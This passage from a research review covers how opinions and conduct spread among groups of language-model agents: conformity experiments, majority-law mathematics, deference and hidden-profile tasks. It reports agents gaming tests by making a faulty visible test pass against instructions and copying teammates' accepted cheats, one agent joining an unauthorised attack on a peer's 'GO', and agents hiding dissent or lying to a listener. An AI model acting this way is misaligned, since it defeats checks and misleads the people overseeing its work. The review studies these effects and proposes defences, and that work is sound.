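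With ten participants, the other word's share rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model had sometimes chosen that word on its own, by 30 points if the model had never used it but it was close in meaning, and by zero if its meaning was very different. For words that the models sometimes used, Gemini 3.8 Flash moved the most, by 73 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 the least, by 33. Going from five participants to ten made little difference.

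Several words could fit most of the blanks, so switching did no harm here. Yielding when undecided and holding firm against an implausible answer is also roughly the right approach in the 70% example. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that this pattern could let a few agents move a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps, even if many agents couldn't move it there at once.

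### Going along in public only

Nearly all these experiments used scripted peers. Soffer and colleagues defend this by arguing that a model receives the same text whether a person wrote it in advance or another agent has just produced it. Scripts also let researchers fix the size of the majority and the quality of its answer. But scripted peers never reply, and objections can't change their answers, so these experiments don't show how often real agents form a wrong majority or how agreement grows over many rounds.

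*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) ran live discussions among 20 agents about policies such as a return to the office. The prompts gave 16 of the agents private objections, but also told them that they wanted to fit in and that others seemed to support the policy. Between 64% (with GPT-4o-mini) and 94% (with Kimi-K2.7) of these 16 agents made supportive or neutral statements in the discussion. When both statements about fitting in and others' support were removed from the prompts, the rates were still 52% to 92%.

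Those rates are probably a poor guide to how an agent behaves after reaching its own conclusion from evidence, because the agents in this experiment played characters whose opinions came from a prompt. The scoring also counted neutral remarks as conformity, although someone who stays neutral has not endorsed anything. The result is still relevant to companies that assign their agents a point of view, such as "security reviewer", and expect them to express it.

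Incentives can have a similar effect between just two agents. In the debates in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), the rate of public agreement was usually below 5%. When one debater's context encouraged it to align with the other, its rate rose above 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 100% for GPT-5.4.

Ni and Zou looked for unspoken disagreement in the model's internal activity. Each of their questions depended on an unstated fact. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, the model must work out that the country is Spain. After scripted peers gave a wrong answer, the researchers decoded the model's internal activity as it began to reply. They checked whether the unstated fact was among the 100 most prominent words, and compared it with an unrelated fact of the same kind.

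In all four models tested, when agents gave their peers' wrong answer, the fact behind the right answer was present more often than an unrelated fact. The gap was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 to 24 points in two other models, and only 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Artificially strengthening the fact behind the right answer restored the original answer in up to 41% of trials with Qwen3.5-4B, but had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou don't conclude that the agents still believed their first answer, because a model can compute a step towards an answer without settling on it.

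Public agreement can therefore overstate or understate how far a group has converged. It understated convergence in a study by Huang and colleagues, where agents adopted a false answer in private more often than they endorsed it in the chat.

### Telling agents to be independent

The simplest remedy is an instruction to think independently. Hussain and Nielbo measured its effect on resistance, the share of correct answers a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and on receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are right. The table gives the changes in both on general-knowledge questions, in percentage points.

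| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the persona of an independent thinker | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Tell it to double-check and reflect | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Tell it to decide on the merits | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Have it reason first, in subjects where it can work out the answer | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Have it reason first, in subjects that depend on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

The first three instructions made models less likely to adopt their peers' answers, but no better at telling when those peers were right. If the model and its peers are never both wrong, the instruction to double-check improves accuracy only when peers who contradict the model are wrong about twice as often as they are right. In the 70% example with independent peers, peers who contradict the model are right more than five times as often as they are wrong.

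Hao and colleagues got a similar result with a different method, giving an instruction that promoted independence to the 20% of agents that seemed most likely to follow their peers. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no measurable gain in accuracy. Weng and colleagues had reported large gains from reflection with Llama3-70B, but under the Trust protocol, reflection raised Qwen2-72B's losses from 30.5% to 45.0%.

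### Reasoning before answering

Having the model reason before it answers is more promising. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, this cut average conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% and made most effects of group labels too small to distinguish from chance. An ally from the other group no longer significantly increased the influence of the model's own group. But the majority was always wrong in this experiment, so it can't show whether reasoning also made the models worse at accepting correction.

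Hussain and Nielbo's results suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the question. In mathematics and the physical sciences, reasoning improved both resistance and receptivity, because the model could work out an answer without its peers. In subjects that depend on recall, it made no clear difference. On hard science questions, which the models often failed even when alone, it raised resistance but lowered receptivity, much as the instructions did.

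Reasoning seems to help when it gives the agent new evidence. A test or a search should provide that evidence more reliably, as Hussain and Nielbo expect, though they did not try it. Running the tests before opening the thread would help a reviewer of the password change more than a prompt about thinking for itself.

### Hiding identities and collecting answers first

Removing names and labels prevents an agent from favouring its own group. Based on the figures from Soffer and colleagues, it would lower conformity to the agent's own group from 16.7% to 13.3%, but raise conformity to the other group from 7.6% to 13.3%. The case for hiding labels is stronger when they contain unverified claims. Conformity reached 35.8% when the agent was told that it and the wrong majority had a safety credential that the one correct peer lacked.

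Anonymity cannot remove the effect of repetition. In Hu and Qu's experiment, a repeated answer with no speaker attached overturned 66.5% of correct answers. Anonymity may also hide information the agent needs. In the 70% example, the agent is justified in switching if three peers judged independently, but not if they repeated one judgment, and it can't tell which happened if the software removes every label. It would be better to hide names and titles but show which model each peer runs on and whether it answered before reading the others.

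Soffer and colleagues recommend that every agent commit to an answer before seeing the others' answers, that the system then combine these answers, and that discussion begin only afterwards. For some tasks, the discussion may add little. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time both after agents reconsidered alone and after they read one another's reasoning, though reading one another's reasoning used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone.

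If discussion follows, the designer must also decide whether each agent should see its own first answer. Hiding that answer made Qwen3.5-4B far more likely to yield to the majority, and Ni and Zou found that it also raised the rate of yielding in Qwen3.6-27B, from 39% to 73%. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the rate fell from 90% to 71%, so designers need to test this choice on the model they plan to use.

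## How opinions and conduct spread through a group of agents

Conformity experiments measure how one agent responds to a fixed set of peers. In a live group, an agent that switches to the majority's answer also enlarges the majority that the next agent sees. Whether this feedback produces lasting agreement depends on how strongly the agents follow a majority, what they can see of one another, and which option they favoured at the start.

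### When a majority sustains itself

Physicists worked out the mathematics of this feedback to explain how the atoms in a magnet line up. Suppose *n* agents each support option A or option B. Their collective opinion is

*m* = (supporters of A − supporters of B) / *n*

so *m* is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. One agent at a time, picked at random, looks at the others and chooses again. It chooses A with probability

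*P*(*m*) = ½ × (1 + tanh(*bm*))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and *b* measures how strongly the majority influences the agent. If *b* is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and if *b* is very large, it joins even a slim majority almost every time.

Counting A as 1 and B as −1, an agent's new choice averages *P* − (1 − *P*), which equals tanh(*bm*). The majority tends to grow if this is further from zero than *m*, and to shrink if it is closer. It holds steady only when

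*m* = tanh(*bm*)

Suppose 60 of 100 agents support A, so *m* is 0.2. If *b* is 1.2, the next agent has a 61.8% chance of choosing A, which is higher than A's current 60% share, so the majority tends to grow. If *b* is 0.8, the chance is only 57.9%, and the majority tends to disappear.

When *b* is below 1, tanh(*bm*) is closer to zero than *m*, so any majority shrinks back toward an even split. When *b* is above 1, an even split is unstable, and any small lead grows until tanh(*bm*) equals *m*. With *b* = 1.2, this happens at an *m* of about 0.66. If neither option has an advantage, chance decides which one gets the majority.

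| Strength of the pull, *b* | Balance, *m* | Share of agents in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93% |
| 2.0 | 0.96 | 98% |

Full agreement requires a stronger pull. Even when everyone supports A, an agent asked again chooses B with a probability of about e^(−2*b*), or 1.8% for *b* = 2. At that rate, a group of 50 has about one dissenter on average, so it will often be briefly unanimous, but a group of 1,000 has about 18. To keep the expected number of dissenters below one, *b* must exceed (ln *n*)/2, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

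### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested whether language models follow this law. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, and news reports described 1,000 agents agreeing without being told to. Each group began evenly split between two meaningless labels, such as "k" and "z". Meaningful labels would have spoiled the test, because the models strongly preferred "yes" to "no". At each step, the software picked one agent, showed it all the other agents' current choices, and asked which label it supported. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing, and they did not see their own previous choice.

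The formula fitted nine of the ten models well. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, tended to go against slim majorities. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

For most models, *b* fell as the group grew, so each had a group size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group tested. The researchers also started with a group of 150 Llama agents and, whenever a group failed to agree, split it according to its members' opinions. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to reach agreement.

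De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that informal human groups hold together up to about 200 people. Two of the models had limits above that size. But Dunbar's number concerns how many relationships a person can maintain, and the agents had no relationships. People shown a list of 1,000 votes could also join the larger side without knowing any of the voters. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, urges similar caution and quotes De Marzo as saying that the results don't show agents can work together on complex tasks.

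### What strengthens or weakens the pull

It isn't clear why *b* fell in larger groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalysed the experiment and attributes the limit to how well agents read the list. Agents recognised a three-to-one majority in a list of any length, but were worse at recognising a slim majority in a long one. If this is right, putting a running count at the top of the thread might let much larger groups agree. However, when De Marzo and colleagues simply asked models to count, list length made no major difference.

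The limit may also have been specific to older models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. The pull to conform stayed about the same or grew slightly as the groups got larger.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (ICML 2026) uses a similar model for small groups, in which *b* is λ*z*/*T*. Here λ is an agent's tendency to conform, *z* is the number of peers it sees, and *T* is the sampling temperature. Doubling the temperature or halving the number of visible peers would halve *b*. The experimental results moved in the predicted directions, with a gradual change around the threshold because the groups were small. The formula can't hold for large groups, because the number of visible peers rises about 26-fold between 20 and 500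 agents, and De Marzo and colleagues saw no comparable increase in *b*.

The evidence on temperature also conflicts. In the ICML study, low temperatures locked groups into agreement and high temperatures prevented it, but De Marzo and colleagues found little difference between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0. Their software gave agents new random names in the prompts, so much of the randomness may have come from there instead of from sampling. Raising the temperature is therefore an unreliable way to keep a group from converging.

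Mixing language models in a group averages their responses. In the majority model, a mixed group forms a lasting majority only if its members' average *b* exceeds 1. A group of agents that all have *b* = 1.5 would settle at 93% agreement, but if half have *b* = 1.5 and half have 0.3, the average is 0.9 and no lasting majority forms. The ICML study found a weaker version of this effect in groups of three. The final opinion *m* ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 when all three agents ran on the same model, and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups.

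### Groups stuck against their own preference

Most real choices aren't between meaningless labels. De Marzo and colleagues added a preference *h* to the formula, which is positive if the model leans towards A:

*P*(*m*) = ½ × (1 + tanh(*b*(*m* + *h*)))

The majority and the preference can now favour different options. With *b* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent whose peers are evenly split chooses A 69% of the time, and a group that starts evenly split will usually settle on A. But a group that starts with nearly everyone on B can stay about 94% in favour of B for a very long time. When *b* = 2, a group can get stuck on B like this as long as *h* is below about 0.27.

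The researchers measured *b* and *h* for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. With Gemma 3 27B, groups of 50 that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" settled on gender self-identification. When 90% started on biological sex classification, almost every group stayed with it. Gemma groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always settled on renewable energy, because the model's preference was too strong for a majority to override. According to the formula, groups could get stuck with more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

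A temporary majority can therefore have a lasting effect. In one test, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, then removed them. The group kept the opinion the 35 had promoted, even though no agent remembered them. According to the formula, the number needed is sometimes less than 10% of the original group. Because the agents respond to what they read, a few prolific posters might have the same effect.

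De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes collective misalignment, by which they mean only that a group has settled against its own usual preference. Their design also makes agents unusually easy to sway, because the agents did not see their own earlier opinions, had little or no chance to reason, and heard no arguments. In Ni and Zou's experiment, hiding an agent's earlier answer made some models much more likely to yield.

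Shared preferences can also shape consequential decisions. In the ICML study, ten agents running GPT-4.1 Nano recommended stock portfolios, and six running GPT-3.5 judged whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the better answer. At low temperatures, the investors settled on portfolios weighted towards American stocks and the judges on favouring GPT-3.5, often within one or two rounds. The portfolios returned less, and the judges agreed less with human judges, than at higher temperatures. Giving agents in the same group slightly different temperatures reduced the bias and improved performance. These are old, weak models, and current ones may have different biases.

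### Agents that meet in pairs

Agents that exchange private messages may never see the whole group's opinion. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this arrangement in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (*PNAS*, 2026). Software repeatedly picked two agents at random and had each choose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters.

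Such a short memory has 1,365 possible states. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far larger than they could practically run. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words.

In groups of 24, interaction changed agents' individual preferences. Llama and GPT-4o groups strengthened a preference for "Mexican" over "American", and they developed a preference for "African" over "White" although single agents had almost none. They also settled more often on "gay" than "straight", although single agents favoured "straight". Single agents' preferences predicted the groups' choices poorly. All four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but two models' groups settled on "her" and the other two models' groups settled on "his".

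Larger groups were more predictable. Among GPT-4o groups that agreed on "African" or "White", the share choosing "African" was 59.9% with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and essentially 100% with 1,000. A few chance matches can establish either word in a small group before any preference has much effect. Chance largely averages out in a large group, so a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the result.

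The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With Llama, the reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of at least six, so a test with three agents would have missed it. Contrary to the general trend towards agreement, large Llama groups often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

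Large groups failed to agree in the first study by De Marzo and colleagues, but here they agreed more predictably. The results are compatible because the designs differ. When agents interact in pairs, the amount each one reads does not grow with the group.

| Study | What an agent sees | Effect of a larger group |
|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues, 2024 | the current choice of every other agent | weaker pull in most models, until full agreement fails |
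| De Marzo and colleagues, 2026 | the current choice of every other agent | same or slightly stronger pull, weaker preference |
| *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* | the last answers of all the other agents, or of a random few | stronger pull, by its formula |
| Flint and colleagues | one partner at a time | a more predictable outcome |

A thread that everyone reads resembles the designs in the first two rows, and direct messages resemble the design in the last row. A limit measured in one arrangement may not hold in the other. *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026) adds that changing the size of a group usually also changes how often each pair of agents interacts, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

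### Like-minded agents that drift

Agents can also change their opinions when nobody in the conversation disagrees. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) gave two agents the same strong political opinion and had them exchange 20 messages in a shared chatroom. The researchers tested nine models on eight topics, including abortion and gun control.

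Agents told to hold conservative views often drifted to liberal ones, but agents told to hold liberal views rarely drifted to conservative ones. Adding agents made little difference. When Mixtral agents started out with conservative views on climate change, at least one message expressed a liberal view in 92% of conversations between two agents, 96% with five and 86% with ten. Nearly all the models gave the assigned opinion when asked directly, so most of this drift would not have shown up in a questionnaire.

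The method may exaggerate the drift. Another model classified the opinion in each message, and the software then rewrote the agent's instructions to match, so a single stray or misread message could become a lasting change of opinion. The choice of classifier also affected how one-sided the drift appeared. The researchers rechecked the two-agent Mixtral conversations with a different classifier and found about the same drift towards liberal views. But they also found drift the other way in 30% of the liberal conversations, where the first classifier had found none.

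The experiment can't show how much of the drift came from talking to another agent. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compared groups with agents that went through repeated rounds alone. The solo agents lost 44% of their initial diversity of opinion. Groups lost more and ended up with more extreme opinions, while solo agents became less extreme. Some of what looks like social influence is therefore the model returning from an assigned opinion to its usual view.

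Groups of AI agents don't reliably show group polarisation, the tendency of human groups to become more extreme in the direction they already favoured. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) looked for the effect in 24 versions of a group discussion and found an average shift of −0.09 scale points, close to zero.

Newer models also differ in how readily they yield to their peers. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), ten agents were assigned firmly opposed opinions and then interacted. Agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed divided, while those running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave up their assigned positions under peer pressure. No single equation fitted all the models, so the majority law is best treated as an approximation and tested on each model.

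### How a forbidden shortcut spreads

Agents can copy conduct as well as opinions, and some on the July 2026 message board joined an attack because their peers had. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this kind of copying through reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, where an agent was counted once for each round it worked.

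Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade code written specially for the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

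Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's code from the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents whose file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work. This gap may overstate the teammates' influence, because some problems are easier to cheat on than others, and an agent is more likely to see a cheat on those. In a cleaner test, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats planted in the file:

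| Model | No cheat in the file | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see a cheat that had been accepted. This may not hold for other Claude models or other settings. Vaid cites an earlier study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

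Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in the file probably came from one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when they read this sentence. Without the sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty team file cheated.

### Permission or know-how

A teammate's accepted cheat might spread because it suggests that cheating is allowed, or because it shows how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both. When a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The code was identical, so the line must have mattered. But 68% is still high, which suggests that a working example is tempting even after the cheater has been penalised. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw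 them still cheated.

The habit also carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, although the new file was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39% if the predecessor had seen the cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty file. The loss of detail in the notes helped here, whereas a fork would have inherited the whole conversation, including the cheat.

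### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

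The planted cheater was probably not the only source of the cheating. It had six neighbours, but about 21 of the 191 ordinary agents in a network (11%) were among the first to cheat, so most of the first cheats must have started elsewhere. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty file.

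When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds. The effect of a warning depended on when and where it appeared. In smaller teams with unlabelled code, a message in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18, but a note above an honest agent's code in an accepted record had almost no effect. Once the software had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a chat warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it has also passed hidden tests.

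A cheat may spread less easily if agents have to announce it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put three agents in a team with a rule-breaking peer that posted a message. Of 420 agents, 332 read the message, and some described cheating as "the team norm". But agents in only 9 of the 140 teams posted anything themselves, and the study found no clear evidence that cheating spread among the three. With so few posts, the study could easily have missed such spread. In Vaid's teams, the software published every agent's code automatically, so a cheat could reach the others without anyone mentioning it.

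## Deference: yielding to another agent and holding back what one knows

Deference depends on who is speaking, whereas an agent can copy a teammate's cheat regardless of which teammate it came from. Deferring is often right, and a group can fail because its members trust a bad source or because they ignore the one member who knows better.

### Believing and obeying

An agent can defer about a fact or about an action, and each needs a different justification. In the password review, an agent defers about a fact if it takes the security lead's word that a reset link expires after an hour. It defers about an action, or obeys, if it deploys because the lead posts "deploy now".

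| | Warranted | Unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| Believing a claim | the speaker is likely to be right about this question | only a title or a confident tone supports the claim |
| Obeying an instruction | the principal gave the speaker authority that covers the action | nobody gave it that authority |

Agents can confuse being correct with having authority. Finding a real security flaw does not by itself give an agent the right to shut the server down, and an orchestrator's diagnosis can be wrong even though the orchestrator is in charge. In July 2026, one agent that had recognised an attack as unauthorised went ahead with it when another agent, which had no authority over the first, posted "GO".

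### How much one opinion should count

For facts, the odds calculation that showed when to follow a majority also works when agents differ in accuracy. If two answers are equally likely at the start and the agents judge independently, the opinion of an agent that is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the ideal weight of one opinion is

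log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

With natural logarithms, an agent that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five of the weaker agents have a combined weight of 2.03 and six have 2.43, so the stronger agent should prevail over five of them but not over six. The stronger agent's answer has a 54% chance of being right against five opponents and a 44% chance against six.

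| Accuracy of one agent | Weight | How many 60% agents it should prevail over |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | none |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 11 |

Ignoring these weights lowers a group's accuracy. A group of one 90% agent and six 60% agents is right 79.3% of the time if each has an equal vote. Following the strong agent alone would raise this to 90%. The ideal weights give 90.1%, because the six weaker agents change the group's answer only when they all disagree with the strong one. Chen's trios of unequal models lost accuracy in the same way, doing worse by majority vote than their best member.

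The rule is hard to apply because the agents have to know each other's accuracy on the question at hand. If the supposed 90% agent is right only 80% of the time, it should defer to four weaker agents instead of six. The weaker agents' opinions must also be independent. If all six run on one model and always give the same answer, they count as one opinion, and the 90% agent's answer should prevail over any number of them.

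### How early speakers can decide for everyone

Deference can hurt the group even when every agent defers sensibly, as in what economists call an information cascade. Suppose agents post their answers one at a time, and each one's own evidence is right 70% of the time. The first two both post A. The third agent's evidence favours B, but two opinions outweigh one, so it posts A as well. The fourth can tell that the third would have posted A whatever its evidence, so it learns nothing from that post and also follows the first two.

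If the first two speakers disagree, their answers cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first, assuming that an agent facing a tie goes with its own evidence. Each pair is right together 49% of the time and wrong together 9% of the time, so a long thread ends in a wrong cascade with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%. Adding agents doesn't help, because those who join after the cascade has started contribute no new evidence. If 25 such agents voted independently, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

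The calculation assumes ideal reasoners who see each other's answers but not the reasons behind them. Posting reasons can break the cascade. If the third agent describes its evidence for B instead of just writing "Agreed", the fourth can take that evidence into account.

### One liar among four scouts

Anthropic tested whether agents can learn whom not to believe. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, such as the speed of one route. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

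The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could find the liar by comparing them. If one scout calls a route fast and another calls it slow, at least one is wrong, but the listener can't tell which. Once two scouts contradict a third, the third becomes the obvious suspect. Anthropic compared the models with one policy that averaged every report and another that excluded the liar as soon as two scouts had contradicted it.

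Newer models came closer to the second policy. On the routing task, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. But these scouts were fairly easy to catch because they lied at a constant rate about things that others could see. A liar could be harder to catch if it told the truth for weeks to earn trust and then lied once about something only it had observed.

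### Facts that only one member holds

In a hidden profile task, the facts that everyone shares favour a wrong option and facts held by single members favour the right one, so believing the majority is a mistake. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus used such tasks in 1985 to study how people pool information.

In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five agents choose between two job candidates by counting positive findings. A shared briefing contained three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the hardest tasks, each agent also had its own private notes, with one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger. Each agent alone therefore counted four to three for the weaker candidate, although the combined findings favoured the stronger by eleven to eight.

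Now suppose each agent posts one of its notes. If every agent posts a note supporting its current choice, each then counts eight notes to three for the weaker candidate, and the group becomes more confident in the wrong answer. If every agent instead posts a note supporting the other candidate, each counts seven to four for the stronger one, and they all switch to the right answer after one round.

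Anthropic tested groups of four agents on hidden profiles, tasks in which the relevant facts are split among the members. In each of 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed a decision about hiring, investment or property and then voted. A majority chose the right option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

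Human groups fail at these tasks in a similar way. Anthropic notes that their discussions converge on what everyone already knows, and that members either never mention their unshared facts or stop pressing them once a consensus has formed. According to research reviewed by Mansuri and colleagues, people also look for confirmation of their first preference. The problem arises partly because more people can mention a shared fact. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one person comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time.

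That arithmetic should matter less for agents, which can post all their notes word for word in one message, so their failures probably depend more on which facts they choose to post and how much weight the others give them. The final votes alone aren't enough to separate these two causes. Comparing the 85% with human performance would require human groups working on the same scenarios.

### Why one level of trust cannot fix both failures

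In both experiments, the listener can see three agents disagreeing with one. It should believe the three if the lone agent is the lying scout, but the lone agent if that agent holds the decisive fact in a hidden profile. Telling the listener to be more sceptical of lone voices would therefore help with the scouts and hurt with the hidden profile, and telling it to be more open would do the reverse.

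One clue that helps an agent tell the cases apart is whether the lone report contradicts the others or adds to them. Two scouts who give different speeds for the same route can't both be right. But "the candidate has excellent references" and "the candidate lied about a degree" can both be true, and the second may matter more even if only one agent has seen the proof. This clue isn't enough by itself, because a liar can invent a fact that nobody else can check.

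Anthropic points out that courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and that reputation discourages lying in markets. But agents usually join a thread with no reputation to lose, among participants who don't remember them.

The trade-off applies to a simple instruction, not to models in general. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so a better model can be harder for liars to fool and also more open to new facts from a colleague.

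### Dissent that nobody hears

The scout and the holder of the decisive fact can influence a group only if they speak. Mansuri and colleagues modeled mathematically what happens when agents keep their disagreement to themselves. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and it sees the others' public answers. If the majority disagrees with its private answer, the agent states the majority's answer with probability *c*, the withholding rate. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*.

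Agents that speak up may reconsider, and the more disagreement they see, the more likely they are to do so. Let γ be the rate at which reconsidering turns wrong answers into right ones, minus the rate at which it turns right ones into wrong ones. If nearly everybody starts out wrong, the few correct agents gain ground only if voiced dissent wins over more agents than withholding loses:

(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*

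This is true when *c* is below a critical rate:

*c*\* = γ/(γ + *a*)

Suppose that every agent facing only disagreement reconsiders, and that 80% of those who do end up right. Then γ is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. If half of the agents who withhold also change their private answer, *a* is 0.5 and the critical withholding rate, *c*\*, is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. At a withholding rate of 30%, the gain from dissent is 0.42 and the loss is 0.15, so the correct minority grows. At 70%, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.35, so it dies out. If agents who withhold never change their private answers, *a* is 0 and the critical rate is 100%, so in this model withholding does lasting damage only when the agents who withhold also change their minds.

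Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine language models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model worked through 120 hiring tasks in groups of five agents. The researchers gave some agents more complete notes, so that between zero and three agents in a group could find the right answer alone. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation and could share one private note. The researchers also collected each agent's private answer through a separate call. They told some groups that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", and told others that the team valued cohesion and that contradicting the team had serious downsides.

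Agents withheld more dissent when told to value cohesion and less when told to be honest. The further a group's withholding rate rose above its critical rate, the less the group gained from discussion compared with a vote taken beforehand. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench (a separate set of 65 hidden profiles) and on a medical diagnosis test, but it was unclear on a test where agents had to combine facts from several documents.

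After recording their predictions, the researchers then directly controlled whether agents withheld their private answers. When the software replaced each public answer with the majority's, nearly all the gain from discussion disappeared in the four models tested. When it published the agents' private answers instead, only GPT-4o-mini improved. The other three had no hidden disagreement to reveal because they already gave the same answer in public as in private.

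Withheld evidence looks like a bigger problem for these models than withheld opinions. Models that reason before answering tended to share notes that supported their own choice, the pattern that turns a count of four to three into eight to three. GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive notes and, although it used them less well, gained more from discussion than the stronger models did.

Turning reasoning off, or down to the lowest setting for Gemini, increased the gain from discussion in all six models where the researchers tried it. This seems to conflict with Soffer and colleagues' finding that reasoning halved conformity, but the agents in that study had everything they needed to work out the answer. An agent in a hidden profile has a misleading set of facts, and reasoning carefully from them leads it to the wrong candidate.

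The strength of a clue also affects whether an agent shares it. Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private clue ruled out one option, and most on the medical test, where most clues were neutral and even the crucial one was weak. Withholding weak clues is reasonable for each agent, but it is a problem for a group whose answer depends on adding up many of them.

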